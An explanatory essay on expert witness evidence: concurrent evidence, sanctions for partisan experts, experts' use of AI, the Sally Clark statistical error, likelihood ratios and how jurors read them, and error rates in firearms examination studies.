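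Judges cannot check an expert's reasoning, but joint statements partly make up for this because each expert has to defend an opinion to someone who can. Judge David Grant, who hears construction disputes, called the statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". His comment appears in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), the main English study of experts giving evidence together after that stage.

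Lawyers call this *concurrent evidence*, or "hot-tubbing". The experts take the oath and work through an agenda based on the disagreements in their joint statement. On each issue the judge asks them in turn for their views, and may invite one to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. The lawyers then ask questions to test an opinion, clarify it or cover something the judge missed. The judge may then summarise the experts' positions and ask them to correct the summary.

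The practice began in Australia's Competition Tribunal and spread to the Supreme Court of New South Wales, where judges were unhappy with partisan experts and aggressive cross-examination. England tried it in Manchester from 2010 and added it to the civil rules in April 2013. In a 2011 family case about the care of a disabled child, the judge estimated that three experts had finished in four hours what might otherwise have taken two days. In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), a competition case, two economists reached some useful agreement on the basic economics but remained "very divided" on how to interpret some of the data.

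For its study, the Civil Justice Council received survey answers from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts.

| Did hot-tubbing... | Judges saying yes | Lawyers saying yes | Experts saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| improve the quality of the evidence? | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| help the court decide disputed issues? | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| save time at the hearing? | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| save the parties money? | 33% | 28% | 45% |

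The experts were much less sure that it made anyone more impartial. When asked whether experts gave evidence in a more "neutral" manner, 44 percent said yes and 42 percent said no. Some lawyers thought experts gave judges less guarded answers because they felt they were helping rather than being attacked. Others found that judges had more trouble spotting a coached expert, or that the informality made it easier for an expert to slip into arguing the client's case. One expert worried about pairing "a shrinking violet" with someone outspoken, because the judge might mistake confidence for knowledge.

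These figures come from small groups of volunteers, and the percentages for judges represent about a dozen people at most. The earlier Manchester pilot produced even less evidence, since only three of its cases had reached trial when the interim report appeared, according to Solicitors Journal's *In the hot seat*. *Experts*, by the pilot's evaluator, the legal scholar Hazel Genn, reports that the main benefits were efficiency and the ease of giving evidence and comparing views. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018) reviewed published judgments as well as the surveys, and in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* they called the evidence "largely anecdotal and impressionistic". Much of it came from specialist courts and tribunals whose members already knew something of the experts' field, and Edmond and his colleagues doubted that it justified wide use of concurrent evidence in ordinary civil courts.

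Experience with concurrent evidence was also uneven in Australia, where the practice is older. Over 60 percent of the judges, lawyers and experts in a 2021 survey had taken part in concurrent evidence fewer than ten times, according to KordaMentha's *ABA Concurrent Evidence Practices* (2021). Half the judges saw "much improvement" over the previous five years, but only 8 percent of the experts did, and some participants called the process "haphazard" (KordaMentha's *Concurrent Evidence Survey Experts perspective*).

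Surveys like these can show that judges find the evidence easier to follow, but not that they reach the right answer more often, because few lawsuits have an independently known answer.

### What happens when an expert breaches the duty

The most direct sanctions fall on the party that hired the expert. If an expert doesn't answer the other side's written questions, the court can bar the hiring party from using the evidence or from recovering the expert's fees. A party that fails to disclose a report needs the court's permission to use it at trial. A party can also lose its expert evidence altogether through long-running procedural failures, as the solicitor McDonnell (2025) warns. These sanctions work well for breaches that are easy to see, such as a missed deadline, but less well for a report that leaves out half the range of opinion, because it may look complete.

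When an expert's partisanship does come out at trial, the judge can give the opinion less weight or ignore it. A judge can also refer a dishonest expert for contempt proceedings. In *Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar* (2019), a doctor first reported that a man had recovered from whiplash within about a week, then signed a version with a much longer recovery after a solicitor asked for changes. The Court of Appeal said his suspended six-month prison sentence was too lenient. Professional regulators can also take action, as the General Medical Council did against the paediatrician Roy Meadow.

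Until *Jones v Kaney* in 2011, clients could not sue their own experts over evidence given in court or work closely connected with it. A drunk driver had hit Paul Jones, a motorcyclist, and his expert, the psychologist Sue Kaney, at first reported that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. After a telephone discussion, she signed a joint statement that the other side's expert had drafted. It said that Jones did not have the disorder and that she had found him deceitful. According to Jones's claim, she later told his solicitors that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed on the phone and that she had felt under pressure to sign. Jones settled for much less than he had expected.

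The UK Supreme Court decided by five votes to two that he could sue her for negligence. The majority was not persuaded that experts needed immunity to speak frankly, and pointed out that barristers had lost a similar protection about a decade earlier without the harm that many had predicted. It also saw no conflict with the duty to the court, since an expert who takes proper care and gives an opinion that hurts the client has done the job they were hired to do. Lord Hope and Lady Hale dissented, partly because they thought Parliament should decide whether to make a change with such uncertain effects.

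The ruling gives experts a good reason to prepare carefully and to read a joint statement before signing it. It probably does less to discourage overstatement. The client can sue, but clients rarely complain that an opinion was too favourable unless an overconfident early report led them to spend money on a hopeless case. The opponent, who suffers most when an expert overstates a conclusion in court, still can't sue.

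### Partisanship despite the duty

Two years after *The Ikarian Reefer*, a report on civil justice by the senior judge Lord Woolf repeated a complaint that experts were "in practice hired guns". Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal later quoted the complaint in a conference paper. Thirty years after the report, a judge found in *Cannestra v McLaren Automotive Events* (2025) that the defendant's expert on snowmobile operations was partial and had acted as an advocate, according to the Expert Witness Institute's summary of the case.

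In a 1999 survey of Australian judges, 35 percent considered bias the most serious problem with expert evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"*. Another 35 percent chose the way experts presented their evidence or lawyers tested it. But "bias" in that survey ranged from an unwitting lack of neutrality to open partisanship, and Martire (2016), a forensic psychologist, wrote that the findings were too old to count as current. One president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, however, who had questioned experts for 32 years and heard them as a judge for four, thought very few deliberately shaped their evidence to suit a client.

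Experts can favour a client without meaning to. The best evidence is an American experiment by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big, but the differences varied between offenders and were smaller on the scale that left less to judgement. The participants weren't writing reports under the English rules, so the study doesn't test the duty directly, but an expert who doesn't notice their own bias can honestly sign a statement of truth.

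Even unbiased experts can give a court a biased picture, because the parties choose which ones to call. Suppose ten engineers honestly disagree about why a bridge failed. Each side will look for the engineer whose opinion suits it best, and the judge may never hear from the eight in between. The STEPS research centre makes this point about concurrent evidence, which may reduce bias at the trial, but by then the selection of experts has already introduced opposing biases. The duty to give the range of opinion should help if both engineers describe the other eight opinions fairly.

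### The duty compared with gatekeeping

The English duty has an advantage over American gatekeeping because it applies from the moment the expert starts work. It therefore covers reports in cases that settle before a judge reads them, and it doesn't depend on a defendant having a lawyer with time to object. It also covers the small qualifications within an admissible opinion, which a judge deciding only whether to admit the expert may never examine.

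The duty's main weakness is that experts can only disclose limits they know about. The witness in Skene's story, who believed his error rate was zero, could have met every duty on Cresswell's list and still misled the court. If a whole field shares the same mistaken belief, the other side's expert may not correct it, and a joint statement will record their agreement. A judge applying Rule 702 can at least ask for studies in which the correct answers were known, although American courts often admitted forensic experts without such studies.

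English judges also do some gatekeeping. In criminal cases, an expert's opinion must be "sufficiently reliable to be admitted", and the court can consider the quality of the data and the validity of the method, according to court directions reproduced by ABC Food Law. In civil cases, a party needs the court's permission to call any expert, and Part 35 limits experts to what the case reasonably requires, but it does not set out a reliability test. A court has good reason to use both gatekeeping and the duty to disclose, because the duty is better at bringing out doubts the expert already has, while gatekeeping is better at finding problems that never occurred to the expert.

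### Experts' own use of AI

Experts now also have to decide how far to rely on AI and what to disclose about it. In a survey published in November 2025 by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, 20 percent of respondents had used AI in their expert work, up from 9.31 percent a year earlier. Most of those users had used it for research. *AI – the expectations for expert witnesses*, by the law firm Kennedys, compares the 20 percent figure with 65 percent of all British workers. The survey attributed the low figure to experts' fear of criticism, which could also make some reluctant to admit using AI. Others may not realise that a search engine or document-review tool includes it.

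In the same survey, 14 percent said they would accept a case in which the solicitor insisted on giving them an AI-generated draft of their report. Mr Justice Waksman, a senior judge, raised this as a concern at Bond Solon's conference. An expert who started from such a draft might not produce independent work even if they agreed with every sentence, because the solicitor's software would have determined which facts and alternatives were mentioned.

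In the American case *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), an expert on AI and misinformation used generative AI to help draft his evidence, which cited academic articles that did not exist. He signed it under penalty of perjury without catching the errors, and the judge excluded it. In June 2025, the High Court warned English lawyers after two cases involving fake citations. Bond Solon argued that the warning was relevant to expert witnesses too.

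Of the experts surveyed, 89 percent wanted specific guidance. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (30 January 2026) holds experts responsible for everything in their reports and sorts uses of AI by risk. Checking grammar is low-risk. Using AI for analysis that supports the opinion is high-risk, and the expert should tell the instructing lawyers and make sure nobody objects beforehand, and keep a record of the prompts. The guidance prohibits handing the whole report over to AI, even if the expert edits it afterwards. It is less clear about the opinion itself. The main text lists generating the opinion as a high-risk use, which would be allowed with safeguards, but the table of examples rates this "Extreme" and requires the opinion to be the expert's own.

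The Academy advises experts who use AI to check whether any rule requires them to disclose it to the court, and to discuss disclosure with the instructing lawyers, who may have little reason to volunteer the information. It does not tell experts to disclose every use. Practice Direction 35 does require a report to name whoever carried out any test the expert relied on and to give that person's qualifications. This requirement is worded for human testers, and the direction does not require the error rate of a program that does the same job.

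## The Sally Clark case and how experts state probabilities

The General Medical Council's case against Roy Meadow concerned a statistic he gave at the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons. Meadow, an eminent paediatrician testifying for the prosecution, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her by ten votes to two, and she spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. The number was wrong, and many people would have misinterpreted even a correct one.

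### How Meadow reached 1 in 73 million

Christopher Clark died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old, and his brother Harry died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Clark* (2003), the pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection, but decided that it too was unnatural after he examined Harry and concluded that someone had shaken him. The experts at the trial disagreed about many of the physical findings, and even some of those who found Harry's death suspicious would have recorded the cause as "unascertained".

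Meadow took his figure from a government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, for which he was writing the preface. The researchers had sorted families by the mother's age, whether anyone in the household smoked and whether anyone earned a wage. In families with none of the risk factors, like the Clarks, the rate was 1 death in 8,543. Meadow multiplied that figure by itself:

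1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He added that Britain had about 700,000 births a year, so two such deaths would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a famous horse race, and winning four years running. (Four wins at 1 in 80 actually come to about 1 in 41 million.)

Multiplying two probabilities gives the chance of both events only if the events are *independent*, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other. Races in different years with different horses may be close to independent. But two brothers share parents and a home, and the Royal Statistical Society (2001) said in a public statement that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second cot death in a family much more likely. It said Meadow's figure had "no statistical basis". Suppose that after one cot death the risk to the next child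 were 1 in 100 (an invented figure). The chance of two deaths would then be about 1 in 850,000, or 85 times what Meadow told the jury.

The Society's president, Peter Green, described two further problems in a *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002). The researchers had chosen the family characteristics from the same data they used to calculate the rates, which can bias the result. The "once a century" claim also applied a figure for families like the Clarks to all 700,000 births, most of which were presumably in other kinds of family.

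The usual safeguards did little to help Clark. Her lawyers did not object to the figure, so the judge never considered whether to exclude it. They did cross-examine Meadow about it, and Professor Berry, a defence witness who had co-edited the study, told the jury that squaring the rate was an oversimplification. The jurors saw a table from the study but not the accompanying text, and Meadow did not mention the caveats in that text. The researchers had explained there that the rates were meant to help direct scarce health care to families at higher risk. They also wrote that they had not accounted for other factors that run in families, and that after a second death it would be "inappropriate to assume maltreatment was always the cause".

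The judge warned the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody could know what effect the figure had, but suspected that the Grand National comparison had a major effect despite the warning. The court also suggested that anyone at the trial could have made a simple check by considering the national programme that advised families who had already lost a baby to cot death, including Harry's parents before he died. If a second death were really a 1 in 73 million event, the programme would have been a waste of effort.

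### Why the court quashed the convictions

Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges accepted that there were arguments against squaring the rate but thought the precise number didn't matter, because the prosecution was making the broad point that repeated cot deaths are very unusual. They considered the rest of the evidence "overwhelming".

The second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly because of laboratory results that the jury had never heard. Tests on samples from Harry's body had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams had received the results in early 1998 and decided they did not explain the death. He did not mention them in any of his statements, and neither side's lawyers knew they existed. When the jurors asked during the trial whether there were blood tests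 for Harry, Williams returned to the witness box and gave answers that were accurate but did not reveal the results. At the appeal, a pathologist named Morris testified that an overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of death, though other doctors disagreed.

The judges did not think Williams had acted in bad faith. They summed up his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it", and thought it was obviously dangerous. An expert who sincerely believes a result is irrelevant doesn't feel they are hiding anything, so a duty to disclose has to cover results the expert has dismissed as well as doubts the expert still holds.

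The court heard only brief argument about the statistics, but said that if the issue had been fully argued, it would "in all probability" have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. The court also noted a problem unrelated to whether the deaths were independent. The jury had to reach a separate verdict on each death, but the 1 in 73 million figure encouraged jurors to consider the two together. If they decided that one was not a cot death, the figure had no bearing on the other.

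### The disciplinary ruling on Meadow

Clark's father complained to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 its panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off the medical register. The panel found no deliberate wrongdoing. According to *Some relief for expert witnesses*, a commentary by Marcovitch, a doctor who sat on the Council's panels, the panel objected that Meadow had gone beyond his competence by "straying into the area of statistics" without revealing his limited understanding of it.

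A High Court judge, Mr Justice Collins, overturned the decision in February 2006. He thought the panel had been too harsh, because Meadow had never claimed to be a statistician and had expected the other side to expose any errors. Collins also held that experts should be immune from professional discipline over honest evidence, except perhaps where the trial judge referred them. The Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) records that the Council appealed but no longer asked for Meadow to be struck off.

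In October 2006 the Court of Appeal held that expert witnesses have no such immunity. But it decided, by two votes to one, that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006). Regulators can therefore discipline experts for going beyond their field, but an honest mistake may not be serious enough to warrant discipline. Clark died in March 2007 of acute alcohol intoxication, according to MOJO Scotland's *On This Day, 2003*.

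The Clark trial weakens Collins's point about the other side. The defence had one of the study's own editors as a witness, yet the figure still reached the jury and was the most memorable number in the case. Under *The Ikarian Reefer*, decided six years earlier, experts had a duty to say when a question fell outside their field. If Meadow had done that, the jury would at least have known that the figure came from someone with no special skill in statistics. The Royal Statistical Society wanted a stricter rule that only qualified statisticians could present statistical evidence. That would probably have kept the squaring out, but doctors can hardly discuss a disease without mentioning how common it is, so courts would have to decide where ordinary medical knowledge ends and statistics begins.

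### The prosecutor's fallacy

Some newspapers reported that the chance that the Clark babies' deaths were accidental was 1 in 73 million. This is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which mistakes the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. The two can be very different. An honest player has perhaps a one in ten million chance of winning a lottery, but when someone wins, nobody concludes that the winner has only a one in ten million chance of being honest. Somebody had to win, and rigging a lottery is even rarer than winning one honestly.

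Clark's jury had to compare two explanations that were both very unlikely before the event, but it heard only how rare two cot deaths were. The Royal Statistical Society wrote that two deaths by murder "may well be even more unlikely". Suppose Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths was right, and that a mother murders two babies in 1 family in 365 million (another figure invented for illustration). Then for every family with two murders, there are five with two cot deaths. If a family has lost two babies and these are the only possible explanations, the chance that the deaths were natural is five in six, before anyone considers the medical findings.

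The judges at the first appeal accepted that this argument had merit, and said that once two deaths had occurred, the figure was "merely a distraction". But they upheld the convictions because of the other evidence.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory has an exact rule for comparing two explanations in the light of new evidence. Suppose a burglar cuts himself on a window, and the blood has a set of characteristics that the defendant shares. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the defendant left the blood, H₂ the hypothesis that someone else did, and E the match. P(H₁ | E) means the probability of H₁ given E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the match:

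P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E)

P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) / P(E)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(E), the overall probability of a match, which is usually hard to know:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

**Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**. The prior odds are how many times more probable it is that the defendant left the blood than that someone else did, given all the evidence except the match. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the match is if the defendant left the blood than if someone else did. The prosecutor's fallacy is treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which is right only if the prior odds are even.

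Suppose one person in 2,000 has these characteristics. A match is certain if the blood is the defendant's and has a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is someone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 2,000. The jury's conclusion should also depend on who else could have broken in. The table assumes that everyone who could have done it was equally suspect before the blood test.

| Who could have broken in | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Chance that the blood is the defendant's |
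| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant or 20 others who knew the house was empty | 1 to 20 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| The defendant or 2,000 others in the village | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The defendant or 200,000 others in the city | 1 to 200,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The blood evidence is the same in all three rows. In the city, about 100 other people would also match, and the blood evidence can't distinguish the defendant from them. An expert who told each jury that the blood was "almost certainly" the defendant's would be right for the group of 20 but badly wrong for the city, even though the laboratory work was correct.

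The same arithmetic applies outside court. A program that reads a chest scan and reports a 30 percent chance of cancer has combined what it found in the image with an assumption about how common cancer is among such patients. If the patient is at much higher risk than the people whose scans the developers used, 30 percent is too low, even if the program read the image perfectly.

### The European scale

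The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), recommends that experts in every forensic discipline use the likelihood ratio when they assess what findings mean for a case. The guideline says experts should give the probability of the findings under each side's account, never the probability that either account is true. If there is no alternative account to compare, experts should say that they cannot assess the strength of the findings.

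Experts may report the ratio as a number, in words, or both. ENFSI gives this scale as an example. The right-hand column, which is not part of the guideline, shows the chance that the first account is true, assuming prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and the lowest ratio in each range.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the alternative | Chance it is true, from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
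| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0.1% |
| 2–10 | weak | 0.2% |
| 10–100 | moderate | 1% |
| 100–1,000 | moderately strong | 9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | strong | 50% |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | very strong | 91% |
| 1,000,000 and above | extremely strong | 99.9% |

The terms on this scale describe how much the evidence should change someone's belief in a proposition, not how probable the proposition is afterwards, so a proposition with "strong support" can still be no more likely to be true than false. Ratios below 1 support the alternative in the same way, so a ratio of 1/50 is moderate support for the defence's account.

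The expert has to choose a ratio before looking up the corresponding words, and the report must indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. This is the main difference from the US Justice Department's guidelines, under which an examiner can claim "extremely strong support" without basing it on a number. On ENFSI's scale, the same phrase requires a ratio of at least a million. A laboratory should also use one scale for all types of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA.

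Often there are no good data on how common a feature is. ENFSI then lets experts rely on their own experience, provided they express it as a probability between 0 and 1, can justify it and don't mislead anyone about how far research supports it. This makes the method usable in many more cases, but a number can look just as precise when it comes from one examiner's memory as when it comes from a large database. The ratio also may not allow for laboratory mistakes. ENFSI notes that the usual figure for a chance DNA match leaves them out. In the burglary, if the laboratory wrongly reported a match for 1 in every 500 people who did not match, these errors would be four times as common as chance matches, and the ratio would fall from 2,000 to about 400.

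Another rule is that, before examining anything, experts should write down what they would expect to find if each account were true. This guards against changing the question to suit the results. In one of ENFSI's examples, the prosecution says that a man kicked in a double-glazed window, so the examiner expects plenty of glass from both panes on his clothes. The examiner finds only two fragments, both matching the same pane. Reporting only that the fragments probably came from that pane would be misleading, because the shortage of glass is evidence that he may not have kicked the window.

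### How jurors understand the ratios

A scale of words helps only if jurors understand the words roughly as the expert does. Kristy Martire, the forensic psychologist who had cautioned against relying on old surveys of judges, tested this with colleagues in two experiments on undergraduates and people recruited online (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013, *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*). They used a similar scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers, a British and Irish body. The results below come from Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an account of a talk by Martire.

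Before and after reading a forensic report, mock jurors estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Some reports gave a likelihood ratio as a number, stating for example that a shoe mark was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made it than if another shoe had. Others gave only the equivalent in words.

| Likelihood ratio | Words on the Association's scale |
| --- | --- |
| 4.5 | weak or limited |
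| 450 | moderately strong |
| 495,000 | very strong |

A ratio of 4.5 is mildly incriminating, so it should make jurors slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. It had that effect on jurors who read the number, but those who read the words "weak or limited" became less inclined to think the defendant guilty. Martire calls this the *weak evidence effect*, and Perkins reports that over half of the participants showed it.

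"Weak support for guilt" probably sounds to jurors like a point for the defence. A less likely explanation is that they assume the prosecution has brought its best evidence, so if that evidence is "weak", the case must be poor. That inference would be reasonable if they had expected something stronger, but it doesn't explain why the number 4.5 had the opposite effect. ENFSI anticipated that readers might mistake weak support for opposing evidence, and it tells experts to add a comment where this could happen. It also offers a second wording, that the findings are "slightly more probable" under one account, which avoids the word "weak". That wording may work better, but Martire's study didn't test it, because participants read the Association's wording.

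Jurors also found the two higher likelihood ratios, 450 and 495,000, about equally incriminating, though the second is 1,100 times the first. That difference can decide a case. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 450 gives about a 4 percent chance that the suspect's shoe made the mark, while a ratio of 495,000 gives a 98 percent chance.

Real jurors might do better than these participants. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) observe in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* that most studies in this area have used written testimony without explaining what the ratio means, whereas jurors usually hear from a witness who can explain it. But an explanation would need a large effect to correct people's failure to notice a thousandfold difference.

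Numbers seem the safer choice for weak evidence, since the number did not backfire. They are also more precise, because "moderate support" could mean a ratio of 11 or 99. American DNA laboratories are moving towards numbers. SWGDAM (2025), the country's working group on DNA analysis methods, says that laboratories must report the numerical ratio whether it favours the prosecution or the defence, except where the result excludes someone. An expert could sensibly give both the number and the words, as long as the number comes first. Language models raise a similar problem, since they often use words such as "likely" to express their own confidence.

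### Whose likelihood ratio?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have a more basic objection. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, accept the equation for posterior odds but argue that forensic scientists have changed its meaning. In Bayesian decision theory, all three terms belong to the person making the decision:

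Posterior odds (juror) = prior odds (juror) × likelihood ratio (juror)

The forensic version replaces the last term with the expert's:

Posterior odds (juror) = prior odds (juror) × likelihood ratio (expert)

They say that nothing in the theory supports this substitution, because the theory describes how one person should update beliefs, not how one person should pass information to another. The substitution would be harmless if every competent person would reach the same ratio, but reasonable people differ on the judgements behind it, including which alternative explanations to consider and how much weight to give each.

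The burglary can illustrate this. The ratio of 2,000 assumed that if the defendant didn't leave the blood, an unrelated person did. Now suppose he has a brother, and that a brother has a 1 in 4 chance of sharing the characteristics. A juror thinks that if the defendant is innocent, there is a 10 percent chance the burglar was his brother. For this juror, the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent is

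(0.1 × 1/4) + (0.9 × 1/2,000) ≈ 0.025

and the likelihood ratio is about 39. On ENFSI's scale, the evidence has dropped from "strong" to "moderate" although nothing about the blood has changed. A juror who multiplied their own prior odds by the expert's 2,000 would overstate the case against the defendant about fiftyfold.

Lund and Iyer would let experts report likelihood ratios, but want them to show how much the ratio varies under different reasonable assumptions. They propose calculating it under a strict set of assumptions, then under progressively looser ones, and reporting the range at each stage. They call the result an *uncertainty pyramid* because the ranges widen as the assumptions loosen. A juror can safely adopt a ratio that stays between 1,000 and 3,000 throughout, but if it varies from 5 to 50,000, the expert's single figure mostly reflects the expert's own choices.

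Some supporters of the ratio reply that a range makes no sense, because the ratio already includes the expert's uncertainty. An expert who is unsure whether a feature occurs in 1 person in 1,000 or 1 in 3,000, and thinks both equally likely, can average the two probabilities and report a ratio of 1,500. This is a sound way for the expert to form a personal opinion, but it doesn't answer Lund and Iyer, who are concerned with how the expert's ratio differs from the juror's. The average covers only the possibilities the expert considered, so it would leave out a brother the expert hadn't thought of.

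ENFSI's guideline contains a better answer, although it came out before Lund and Iyer's paper. It requires experts to name the alternative they used for comparison, disclose the basis for their probabilities and reconsider if the circumstances change. It also recommends testing how much the likelihood ratio changes when the probabilities do. ENFSI maintains that a personal probability is not arbitrary if it is based on a body of knowledge that others can audit. In an earlier version of their paper, Lund and Iyer (2016) argued that this is not enough, because stating assumptions helps a trained reader judge whether an analysis is reasonable but does not tell a juror what other reasonable analyses would have found.

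In that version, Lund and Iyer suggested that experts who can't give a well-supported range should describe what they did and what happened in comparable cases with known answers, and let jurors form their own view. ENFSI had already taken the opposite position in a 2010 statement, which Biedermann, Champod and Willis (2017) quote: "reporting results of analysis alone may be misleading". ENFSI's concern is reasonable, because jurors told only that two glass fragments have the same refractive index can't work out whether such a match is common or extraordinary, which is why they need the expert. Lund and Iyer's demand for a range also seems right where the ratio rests on an examiner's experience, but seems less pressing for a good DNA profile where the possible alternatives are clear and the data are plentiful.

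### What the expert leaves to the fact finder

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator now tells experts, in *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), to report only how strongly their observations support one proposition over the other. Deciding whether that proposition is true requires all the evidence and "falls to the trier of fact", meaning the court. The Regulator supplies a passage explaining this for experts to include in their reports.

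Experts should also say what kind of question they have answered. Whether a fibre came from the defendant's jacket, whether he attacked someone and whether the attack was a crime are three different questions. ENFSI gives the example of two rare fibres on a victim that match a suspect's jacket. The fibres may be good evidence that they came from the jacket, but if an assault would have left many more, finding only two may count against the claim that the suspect committed it. The Regulator says that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers" on questions that science cannot settle, such as whether someone was reckless.

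Under this division, the medical experts at Clark's trial would have said how much more probable the bruises, bleeding and other findings were if someone had harmed the babies than if they had died naturally. The prior odds would have compared the rarity of double cot deaths with the rarity of double murders, and a statistician could have helped the jury with both. Meadow gave a figure only for double cot deaths, got it wrong, and presented it in a way that sounded like a conclusion about Clark's guilt.

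The likelihood ratio can depend on facts that the jury has to decide, so the division between expert and jury is not as clean as the equation suggests. An expert can often deal with this by giving a separate ratio for each serious alternative. In the burglary case, the expert would report that the match is 2,000 times more probable if the blood is the defendant's than if it came from an unrelated person, but only four times more probable than if it came from his brother. The jury can then decide from the other evidence whether the brother was near the house.

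## Error rates and inconclusive answers in firearms evidence

An expert can calculate a likelihood ratio for a blood match if someone has counted how common the characteristics are. Nobody has made such a count for the marks that guns leave on ammunition, although American laboratories completed more than 142,000 firearm and toolmark examinations in 2014, according to *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*. To judge how reliable the results are, courts have relied on studies in which researchers fire the guns themselves and test whether examiners can tell which gun a bullet came from. These studies usually give a false positive rate of about 1 percent, but the same answers can give a rate of 35 or 66 percent, depending on how one scores "inconclusive".

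### What an examiner compares

A gun barrel has spiral grooves that make the bullet spin, and its inner surface scratches the bullet on the way out. Firing also leaves marks on the cartridge case, the metal container that holds the powder. The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Abruquah v. State* (2023) describes three kinds of mark. *Class characteristics*, such as the number and direction of the grooves, are common to every gun of a model. *Subclass characteristics* are common to a batch, such as marks from a flawed tool that the factory used to cut several barrels. *Individual characteristics* come from random imperfections or later damage, and examiners use them to tell one gun from another.

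The examiner fires test shots from the suspect's gun and compares the class characteristics first. If they differ, the bullet came from another gun, and reaching that conclusion takes little judgement. If they agree, the examiner compares the finer marks under a microscope and decides whether there is "sufficient agreement" for an identification. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's main body, defines this as agreement so close that the chance of another tool having made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility". The agreement must also exceed the best known between marks from different tools.

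AFTE acknowledges that this judgement is subjective. It doesn't say how many scratches must match, and there is no set standard for telling a subclass mark from an individual one. Examiners who have seen different near-matches in their careers may therefore apply different thresholds.

An examiner who can neither identify nor eliminate the gun answers "inconclusive". AFTE divides this answer into A (some agreement, but not enough to identify), B (no clear agreement or disagreement) and C (some disagreement, but not enough to eliminate).

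### Two large studies and three error rates

Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols of one model (*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, 2014). Each examiner received 15 sets of four cases, three from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in ten, but the examiners didn't know these numbers.

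The FBI and the Ames Laboratory later ran a harder study, which Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) describe in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. Its 173 examiners compared bullets as well as cartridge cases. The researchers chose steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and mostly used guns whose parts were made one after another and so were likely to share subclass marks.

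| Items compared | True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartridge cases (Baldwin) | same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 |
| Cartridge cases (Baldwin) | different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |
| Bullets (Monson) | same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Bullets (Monson) | different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |
| Cartridge cases (Monson) | same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 |
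| Cartridge cases (Monson) | different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 |

A false positive is an identification when the items came from different guns. Baldwin's examiners made 22 of them in 2,178 answers. The false positive rate is

- 22 / 2,178 = 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct;
- 22 / (22 + 1,421) = 1.5% if they are left out;
- (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 34.8% if they count as errors.

The same calculation for all three sets of different-gun comparisons gives:

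| Items compared | Inconclusives correct | Left out | Inconclusives wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartridge cases (Baldwin) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Bullets (Monson) | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Cartridge cases (Monson) | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |

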